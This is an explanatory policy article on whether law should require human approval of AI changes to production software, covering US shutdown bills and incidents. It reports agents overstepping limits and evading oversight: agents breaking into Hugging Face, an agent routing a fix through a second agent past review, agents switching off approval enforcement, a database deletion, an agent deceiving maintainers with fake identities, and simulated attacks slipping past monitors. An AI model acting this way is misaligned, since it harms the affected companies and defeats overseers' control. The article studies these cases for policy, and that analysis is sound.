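# Should regulators require human sign-off before AI systems change production software?

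## What a human sign-off rule would require

A human sign-off rule would legally require a person to approve an AI system's changes to production code before they take effect. Production code is the software and configuration that run a live service, such as a bank's payment system, as opposed to drafts and test copies. The rule is aimed mainly at AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them edit files, run commands and act on other systems.

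In July 2026 agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company, and members of the US Congress have since pressed a series of AI bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes three of them: the Frontier Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. They deal with audits of developers, emergency shutdown and standards for tracking agents, and as described there, none would require a person to approve individual code changes. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Kainan and Hershman point out in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that those duties begin to apply only in December 2027 and do not automatically govern a tool that developers use to build another product. As of early November 2026 no jurisdiction appears to have adopted a general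 sign-off rule, though a narrow provision in one industry's regulations could easily be overlooked.

Some people think the law should require a person to approve every change an AI system makes to production code. Others think the law should leave approval to each company. A middle position is risk-tiered approval, in which the law requires a person's approval only for changes classed as high-risk.

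### How much code such a rule would reach

At some large developers, a rule covering every change made by AI would cover most software changes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* gives earlier Google figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% in late 2025. If Pichai's description is accurate, Google already has some form of human approval for this code, so a legal rule would change less there than the 75% figure suggests.

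Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports higher shares. In June 2026 it said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering its production codebase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The 90% in that headline is the leadership's estimate when scripts and experimental code are included. The newest figure, over 90% of codebase contributions in September, comes from 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which attributes it to Anthropic's amended share-offering document. 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, labels the brief as AI-generated, so the figure needs checking against the filing.

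These figures all come from the companies themselves and don't measure the same thing. Thubron warns that some count new code, while others count shipped code or work that AI only assisted. Anthropic also concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in real output. Volume still matters for a sign-off rule, though, because someone has to approve the extra lines even if they add little value.

### The path of one change

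*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) is an unusually detailed record of how agents' changes reach a live product. Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up with a three-person engineering team, traced 786 proposed changes that the company accepted between July and October 2026.

At Anthropic, a change starts with a written brief. An agent takes the brief and edits files in its own working copy, where nothing it does can affect customers. A law could require a person to approve the plan at this stage. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes such a step, in which Claude assesses the security risk of each project design and teams may approve their own project if Claude rates the risk low enough. This is an insider's account, since Clinton, who wrote it, is the company's deputy chief information security officer.

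The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase, held for checks and review. Automated tests come next, and these can be risky because they may run with access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub, which hosts the code of Bashi AI and many other companies, therefore holds the tests by default when the change comes from Copilot, its own AI agent, until someone clicks a button to approve them, according to its *Review output from Copilot*. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive this approval to get test results faster, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced.

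When most people speak of sign-off, they mean review, in which a reviewer looks at a proposed change and approves it or asks for corrections. Bashi AI required a passing test run and one approval from an account other than the author's before a pull request could be merged, or accepted into the shared codebase. In one typical case, an engineer's pull request of 922 changed lines passed its tests, received an approval on its final version, and was merged less than a minute after the last check finished.

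A rule could also require sign-off for deployment, the release of merged code to the live service, and for rollback, the return of the service to an earlier version when a release goes wrong. Because a rollback is itself a change to production, an agent that detects a fault in its own release would need a person's approval before undoing it, unless the rule exempts rollbacks.

Whether a rule requires approval at merge or at deployment affects what the approver reviews. Bashi AI accepted 772 changes into its main branch in the period but made only five releases to production. A person approving at merge judges one change, which may not go live for days, while a person approving at deployment judges a bundle of changes. Companies also don't all take the steps in the same order. Manji notes that Anthropic has moved its automated testing to after the merge and before deployment. A statute that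 required approval "before merge" would make people there approve code before the automated tests had run.

### Five kinds of access

Proposals to keep AI systems away from live software often group at least five kinds of access together, and a ban would affect each kind differently.

| Kind of access | What the agent can do | What a ban would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Inspect code, settings and logs | Drafting, and also AI searches for security faults |
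| Proposing changes | Open a pull request | Agents' own submissions; a person could still type in an AI suggestion |
| Merging | Accept a pull request into the shared codebase | Acceptance by agents, but not authorship |
| Deploying | Release merged code to the live service | Releases and repairs that no person starts |
| Administering the controls | Change who must approve, or switch checks off | Removal of the sign-off requirement by the agent it binds |

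The usual sign-off rule lets AI systems read code and propose changes freely but requires a person to approve merges or deployments. To be effective, it must also ban AI systems from administrative actions such as changing the approval settings. At Bashi AI, the agents worked through Manji's own account, which had administrator rights. Agent sessions made every change to the approval settings that he found in his transcripts, and on several occasions they turned enforcement off for a single merge and then back on.

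The kinds also overlap in practice. Manji observes that on GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also lets an identity submit reviews. At his company, any push to the production branch deploys automatically, so anyone who can merge into that branch can deploy.

Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigated alerts. It could read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it could not deploy anything. After a model upgrade, it used Slack, the workplace chat service, to ask a second Claude agent that could write code to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that an agent's access includes its access to other agents. A legal definition based only on each agent's own permissions would not cover this indirect access.

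### Four choices for the drafters

A sign-off rule would have to specify which kinds of AI involvement trigger it, which software it covers, who may approve changes, and what they must do before approving.

Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, describe two ways of using AI that can produce the same code. In one, a developer works with an AI agent in an editor, reviews its work and commits the result. In the other, an agent on a remote machine takes a task, then writes and submits the code unsupervised. A rule covering both would apply to a large share of ordinary programming, but a company could avoid a rule covering only the second by having an employee submit the agent's code. The two are also hard to tell apart afterwards. Among Manji's 786 pull requests, labelling depended on the team's habits rather than on who wrote the change. Only 229 carried an explicit sign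 of AI involvement, and he classed another 428 as agent work because they came from his own account, which his agents used.

A sign-off rule would have to specify which services it covers, perhaps hospitals and banks, and which changes to a company's code need approval. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, recommends that at least one person other than the author review changes to certain build and deployment files, but not ordinary application features. Anthropic likewise sorts its codebase by risk, and Clinton reports that some entire codebases require strict human approval. The practice extends beyond AI companies. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes.

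If a rule protects only some branches, agents can merge changes into the others without breaking it. Bashi AI protected only its main and production branches. In October, without violating company policy, an agent merged a chain of pull requests, each built on the one before, into one another through unprotected branches. The merges took less than a minute and were finished before the pull requests' tests had run.

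A human sign-off rule would have to specify that a person gives the approval, because software could now satisfy a law that required only "an approval". On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a codebase requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths.

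The rule would probably also have to specify who may approve a change. Separation of duties, the principle that the author of a change may not approve it, is hard to apply when the author is an AI agent, because the employee who instructed the agent did not write the change but is not an independent reviewer either. For changes made by Copilot, GitHub does not count the requester's approval and requires one from another reviewer. A sole developer would have no colleague to provide it. Lawmakers could go further and require a certified approver, someone whom a regulator or professional body recognizes as qualified, but that assumes a profession with enough members to do the work.

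A sign-off rule would have to define what the reviewer must do. An overview by the Social Science Research Council found that US bills on human involvement in automated decisions use "oversight", "significant oversight", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review", among other terms, with no shared sense of what the person has to do. For code, a rule could require the reviewer to read every changed line, compare the result with what the company asked for, confirm that the tests passed, or simply accept responsibility, and these duties involve very different amounts of work.

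Current practice is a poor guide to what sign-off should require. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of developers said they compared agents' output with the requirements, 56% said they inspected the changed lines, and 38% said they relied on automated tests. Requiring developers to read the changed lines would therefore go beyond what many of them report doing now. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that the engineer had checked the findings of AI review agents and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read all of it. Anthropic goes further for part of its code. Claude reviews and merges changes, the company logs the reasons for each approval, and people later examine a sample weighted toward riskier changes. This may be a sensible control, but it would not satisfy a rule that requires a person's approval beforehand.

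### Standing rules and temporary orders

A sign-off rule would apply at all times, even to changes that raise no suspicion. A temporary order follows an incident, usually covers particular systems, and expires. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide for temporary orders. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

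Amazon reportedly used both forms after a run of failures in March 2026, although the facts are in dispute. One outage on its shopping site reportedly lost it about 120,000 orders, and another, three days later, 6.3 million. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* described a three-month period in which engineers on the affected systems needed extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks. These requirements covered critical changes whether or not AI was involved. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on an internal email obtained by the Financial Times, reported something closer to a sign-off rule, in which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied to Fortune (2026) having such a requirement, and said that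 only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

A company or a regulator can manage with a crude rule for ninety days by requiring approval for every change to the affected systems, accepting the delay, and settling unclear cases by phone. A standing rule must define in advance what counts as an AI change. It must also specify whether an emergency change, made under a shortened procedure and reviewed afterwards, may go live before anyone signs off.

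## Emergency shutdown powers and how a sign-off rule differs from them

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identified the model that escaped its test environment as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

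The sponsors of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) evidently started work before the breach became public, since the copy on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July. The breach made the bill urgent, and later incidents added to the pressure. On 6 August, Lieu told CNBC that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization and that Congress should pass the bill this year, according to Ted Lieu's office (2026).

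### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product incorporating one, offers it to outside users, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A large software company that sells a product built on someone else's model could therefore fall under the bill, while a bank that uses an agent only on its own code would not. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

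Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. Any of the following would count as a covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
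- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include changing safety restrictions without authorization and gaining access to the system's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

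Only the provision on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. If an agent's faulty update took a shopping site offline for a day, the losses would normally have to reach $100 million before DHS could act. An agent that pursued an unintended goal and removed one of its own restrictions could qualify for DHS action even if no one lost money.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which may rule out the incident that made the bill prominent. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could respond that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in one. The bill also doesn't require a system to have been released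 in order to be covered. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would surely argue that the exclusion applies. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence to the bill.

DHS could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a sequence in which officials first limit access, reduce computing resources or disable one capability, and only then suspend the system or shut it down. The Act permits that sequence but doesn't require it. Its list of milder measures, which includes slowing a system down and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, is in a separate provision that requires DHS only to consider them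 when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary, and report to Congress on why it had acted.

The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to decide, and a request it didn't answer would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no date on which an order lapses, so an order would stay in force until DHS withdrew it or a court struck it down.

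Penalties can reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in each case after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost as much as it earned from the system in the previous year.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will be better placed in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and that Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

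### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in an emergency shutoff. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

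The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reported that Paul had "officially killed" the attempt. If that means the bill itself, it is an overstatement, because an objection to unanimous consent blocks only the faster way to pass it. Paul's worry about breadth is reasonable for a mandate that covers "advanced" models without specifying which ones. It applies less to Lieu's bill, whose cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most medical software.

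Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, a federal agency called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for finding the AI agents on an organization's network, verifying who built them, monitoring them, and revoking their access or actions at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. For other organizations, the standards would be guidance. The bill would not give anyone the power to shut down a model. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, network security and internet infrastructure companies that might well sell products that meet the standards.

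The bill's formal status is unclear. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, were introducing it on 3 September. Gottheimer's release gave the date as 9 September, and a week later WLRN still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

Two broader bills also contain powers to stop AI systems. Under the Frontier Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the government could act before any incident occurred. Lori Trahan, a lead sponsor, is reworking the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg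 Casar, would create a federal department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or rendered inoperative. It would also require government approval before a company deployed certain advanced models, but that approval would apply to whole models and would not determine who approves the code they later write. The bill remained in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

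### The June order against two Anthropic models

A month before the Hugging Face breach, the US government used an export-control order that led Anthropic to take its two most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

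The order's legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). These regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the letter, seen by Bloomberg News, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity work, and called the response disproportionate.

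Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, Americans included, although the letter did not tell it to shut them down. The company said it had to do so to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* observes that it did this rather than try to separate its users by nationality. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into internal tools, customer services or code-management systems faced an interruption even if all their staff were American, and the law firm advised finding every connection to the model and disabling or rerouting it.

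The licence requirement lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

The June episode helps the case for Lieu's bill in one respect. The government can already use export controls as a shutdown order, and doing so in June required neither an incident nor a public explanation. Lieu's bill would at least list the triggers and require DHS to explain its actions to Congress. But it would leave the export controls in place, so a future administration could use whichever power was more convenient.

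The events of June also showed that a narrow order can become a complete shutdown when a company can't stop the forbidden use without stopping everything else. Anyone drafting an order against only some of an AI system's activities would face the same difficulty.

### Objections to shutdown, and the replies

Critics doubt that a large AI system has an ordinary off switch. Such a system runs on many computers at once, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* concludes that there is "no single plug to pull". This matters less when the developer hosts the model, because it controls the machines and can refuse every request. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, but it was cutting off ordinary customers, and neither model was trying to stay running.

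Companies can also shut down less than a whole model. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though this is the seller's own claim. The approach still answers part of the objection, because an agent spread across many machines may depend on a few passwords and access keys.

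A shutdown switch is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the breach. An AI monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgment after studying the attack.

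In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic reported running 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. Half of the attacks got past the monitoring all ten times, and only eight were caught all ten times. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, so these results don't give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour. But they suggest that a government waiting for proof of a covered incident could wait too long.

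A shutdown order is harder to enforce against a copy that the company doesn't control. Semafor reported that models can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have already caught models attempting all three. An order to OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop a copy running on a stranger's server abroad. A developer also couldn't recall a model whose weights it had published. Lieu's bill would let DHS investigate outside the United States where the law allows, but an investigation would not shut down a copy running there.

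The most ambitious reply is to build the control into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid licence. According to Axios, the think tank says that current versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. The proposal is therefore a long-term project and would not help in an emergency next year.

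The objection with the most evidence behind it is that a shutdown can disrupt services that depend on the model. If the government shuts down a model that runs a hospital's scheduling or a bank's fraud checks, much of the harm falls on patients and customers. Lieu's bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup. These provisions are sensible but weak, since DHS could consider both things and then leave them out of the rules. A backup also has to exist before the shutdown order is issued. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models, but an order covering everything a developer offers would leave its customers with no backup from that developer.

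### What each tool would catch

A sign-off rule would probably not have prevented the breach that prompted Congress to act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than proposing a change to production code and waiting for a decision, and an agent that has already escaped its test environment is unlikely to stop for a reviewer. Supporters of sign-off are therefore wrong to use the breach as their main example. Better isolation or quicker detection might have worked.

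Sign-off suits a different kind of failure, in which an agent follows its company's normal release process and produces something harmful. For example, the Anthropic agent tried to push a fix through a second Claude, and a human review gate caught the attempt. No federal official could have intervened in time, or would have had much reason to try.

A shutdown order does not remove code that an AI system has already put into production. Suppose a bank discovers that a model has been introducing the same security flaw into its payment software for months. Shutting down the model would prevent new flaws, but the old ones would remain until the bank's engineers found and removed them, without the tool they normally use. If people had reviewed each change before it went live, they might have caught the flaw early, provided they were able to recognize it.

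Shutdown powers and sign-off rules also impose their burdens at different times. A shutdown power adds little burden in an ordinary week beyond the expense of keeping the switch working, but it causes major disruption on the day someone uses it. Sign-off adds a little work to every change, whether or not anything is wrong. DHS might issue shutdown orders very rarely, but a universal sign-off rule would have required a person to approve each of Bashi AI's 786 changes that counted as AI work.

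### Suspending only write access

An order suspending only AI systems' ability to change production code would fall between an emergency shutdown and a sign-off rule. None of the bills described above explicitly proposes such an order. The closest language in Lieu's bill is its reference to "disabling or restricting a capability", and the Stop Rogue AI Act's standards on revoking an agent's access would provide some of the method for carrying out the order.

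Such an order would suit a case where the government had reason to distrust a model's code but no reason to think the model was dangerous in conversation. Companies would withdraw the credentials that let agents merge code, deploy it, or change the approval settings. Agents could still read code, look for faults and open pull requests. People could still merge the agents' changes, so in practice the order would be a sign-off rule lasting a few weeks.

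| Activity | Full shutdown order | Suspension of write access | Standing sign-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users' questions | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Reading code and drafting changes | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Merging and deploying by agents | Stops | Stops | Needs a person's approval first |
| Actions other than code changes, such as issuing refunds | Stops | Continues | Continues |
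| Attacks on outside systems | Stops, if the company still controls the agent | Continues | Continues |
| Code that AI has already put live | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The table shows why this would be the wrong order to issue during a breach like Hugging Face's, because an agent can attack another company without write access to its own company's production code. The order also wouldn't stop the customer-service agent in the refund example unless it covered data, since paying out refunds changes records in a live database but doesn't change the software. An order that did cover data would stop many ordinary AI services and begin to resemble a full shutdown.

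It is also unclear who should receive the order. A model's developer can refuse all requests, but it often can't tell which ones will change a customer's live software. The customer controls write access to that software, and Lieu's bill generally doesn't cover customers. A hospital that uses an agent to maintain its own systems, for example, does not sell the technology or earn $500 million from it. A power to suspend write access would therefore have to cover more organizations than the shutdown power, even though it would be the milder measure, and DHS would have to contact thousands of them instead of a few developers.

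Those organizations would then have to find and withdraw their agents' permissions. If the agents have their own accounts, this might take minutes. At Bashi AI the agents worked through the technical lead's account, so withdrawing their access would have meant withdrawing his too. An organization in that position might switch its agents off to be safe, as Anthropic did with its models in June. The order would also have to cover indirect routes, such as a branch that deploys automatically on every push.

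The organizations that rely most on agents would find the order hardest to follow. If a company's software reviews and merges changes by itself, as Claude does for part of Anthropic's code, the company may not have enough people ready to take over, and urgent security fixes would have to wait in the same queue as other changes. If the order took effect on a Friday evening, as Lutnick's did, the company would have to find reviewers over the weekend.

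## The case for requiring human sign-off on every AI change

The argument for universal sign-off has four steps. AI agents sometimes take actions nobody asked for. In production, these actions can cause harm that is hard to undo. An approval that the agent can't give itself stops a bad decision before it takes effect. Companies competing on speed will drop that approval unless the law makes all of them keep it.

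### Agents exceed their instructions

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze, after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 agent failures and demonstrated attacks, records the incident as real data loss.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents. Coding agents account for 67 of them, more than any other type of system. Incidents with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but companies also used many more agents in 2026, so the rise doesn't show that agents became less reliable. The incidents most relevant to a sign-off rule are the 27 whose root cause was that an agent could take a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation,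 a limit or narrower access.

Agents also overstep in controlled tests. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. Many such edits would be harmless. But the agents often still appeared to finish their tasks, so a company that checked only the end result would have missed the extra changes.

The Anthropic agent that asked a second Claude to push its fix overstepped less obviously. Clinton says it acted on its own initiative, although Anthropic required fixes to come from a separate agent working with a human reviewer. The request followed a model upgrade, so a company that trusted an agent because of its record would have to reconsider that trust whenever the underlying model changed.

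### Some production damage is hard to undo

One of the best-documented cases of an AI agent damaging a production system happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. Its founder and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts of the incident.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, a test copy of the service. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command that deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

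Crane, the founder, had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could delete anything. Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account, the broadest access Railway offers. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, but its programming interface carried it out immediately.

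The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, so the deletion was reversible, but only by the provider and only after an outage that Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put at 30 hours.

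Data loss was also the most common harm in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, occurring in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents. Rolling back the software doesn't restore deleted records. This step of the argument is weaker for the many ordinary code changes that are much easier to reverse.

PocketOS is also an awkward example for supporters because the agent never opened a pull request, so a law requiring approval at merge would not have applied. The law would have to cover direct commands to live infrastructure, and probably stored data as well. Crane's own proposal does this by requiring confirmation for destructive operations in a form that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message or email.

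### An approval the agent can't give itself

Companies often try to control agents with written instructions, which Crane calls "advisory, not enforcing". PocketOS's agent had rules against destructive actions, and after the deletion it listed the rules it had broken. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the instructions didn't stop it.

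An agent can also lose an instruction to seek approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she believed it lost that instruction when it summarized its conversation history. An email server that blocked deletions until she approved them would have stopped the agent even if it had lost the instruction.

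The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a harder test of human approval. In July 2026, it had seven models make 122 attempts at hacking exercises, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. The *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of those attempts. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

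Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduces the sequence of events from AISI's technical paper. The agent presented its pull request as a small fix for a crash and said it had reviewed the code itself. It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. When another user warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to vouch for the change, timing the message so the support would look independent. A human maintainer refused to approve the code.

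This is good evidence that a person can refuse a persistent and deceptive agent. But a public warning helped the maintainer, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". After the report, security specialists warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). A basic sign-off rule would create such a process, so a determined agent would need to deceive only one person.

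AISI also cautions that its test conditions partly enabled the behaviour. Some misconfigured prompts led the agent to wrongly treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended scope. The approval that worked was the target's own. A sign-off rule binding AISI would not have stopped the agent because, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it was attacking an outsider.

The human approval step at Anthropic worked in calmer circumstances. Clinton doesn't report anything wrong with the fix itself, so the case shows that requiring approval can stop a change from reaching production by an unauthorized route. Whether reviewers recognize faulty code needs separate evidence.

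### Competition and the pressure to drop checks

A company that drops human approval gets the full benefit of the time saved, but some of the harm from a failure falls on others, such as the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS. If one company ships faster by dropping approval, its rivals have a reason to do the same, even if they would all prefer that the whole industry kept it. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of dropping it first.

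There is decent evidence that people give up approvals to save time. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who switched off the prompts to approve each command from their AI agents, because the prompts interrupted their work. Their development environments also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents then deleted production tables. Nobody lost any data, because the tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, but no independent check would have stopped the agents from deleting something valuable. The paper offers this as an illustration and makes no claim about how common it is.

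Anthropic faced the same pressure on a larger scale. Clinton writes that once most developers were running several agents at a time, human code review limited how fast the team could move. So Anthropic automated more of the review and reserved human review for regulated or truly critical code.

No rival appears in either example, though. The developers wanted fewer interruptions, and Anthropic had a bottleneck. One could plausibly infer from such cases that competition would push a whole industry to abandon human approval, but they don't demonstrate it.

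There is also at least one counterexample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a team at Vercel, a web software company, that requires a person to approve every merge, although agents write 25 to 35% of its merged pull requests. By the team's own count, its open issues fell from 1,022 to 844 in four weeks, but there is no baseline for comparison. The example helps supporters argue that universal approval is practical, since it evidently didn't bring the team to a halt, but it weakens their claim that only a law can preserve the check.

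The competitive argument also depends on the check being worth preserving. Clinton cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Intercom reported that deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell 35%. If these results are typical, competition may be removing some approvals that did little good.

### Amazon's disputed outages

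Supporters often cite Amazon as a company that learned to put people back in charge. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the company's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One stopped customers from checking out for about six hours.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the same note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, set out the disputed requirement for senior sign-off. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

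Amazon denies that it has the requirement and that AI-written code played any role in the incidents. It says only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems then let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

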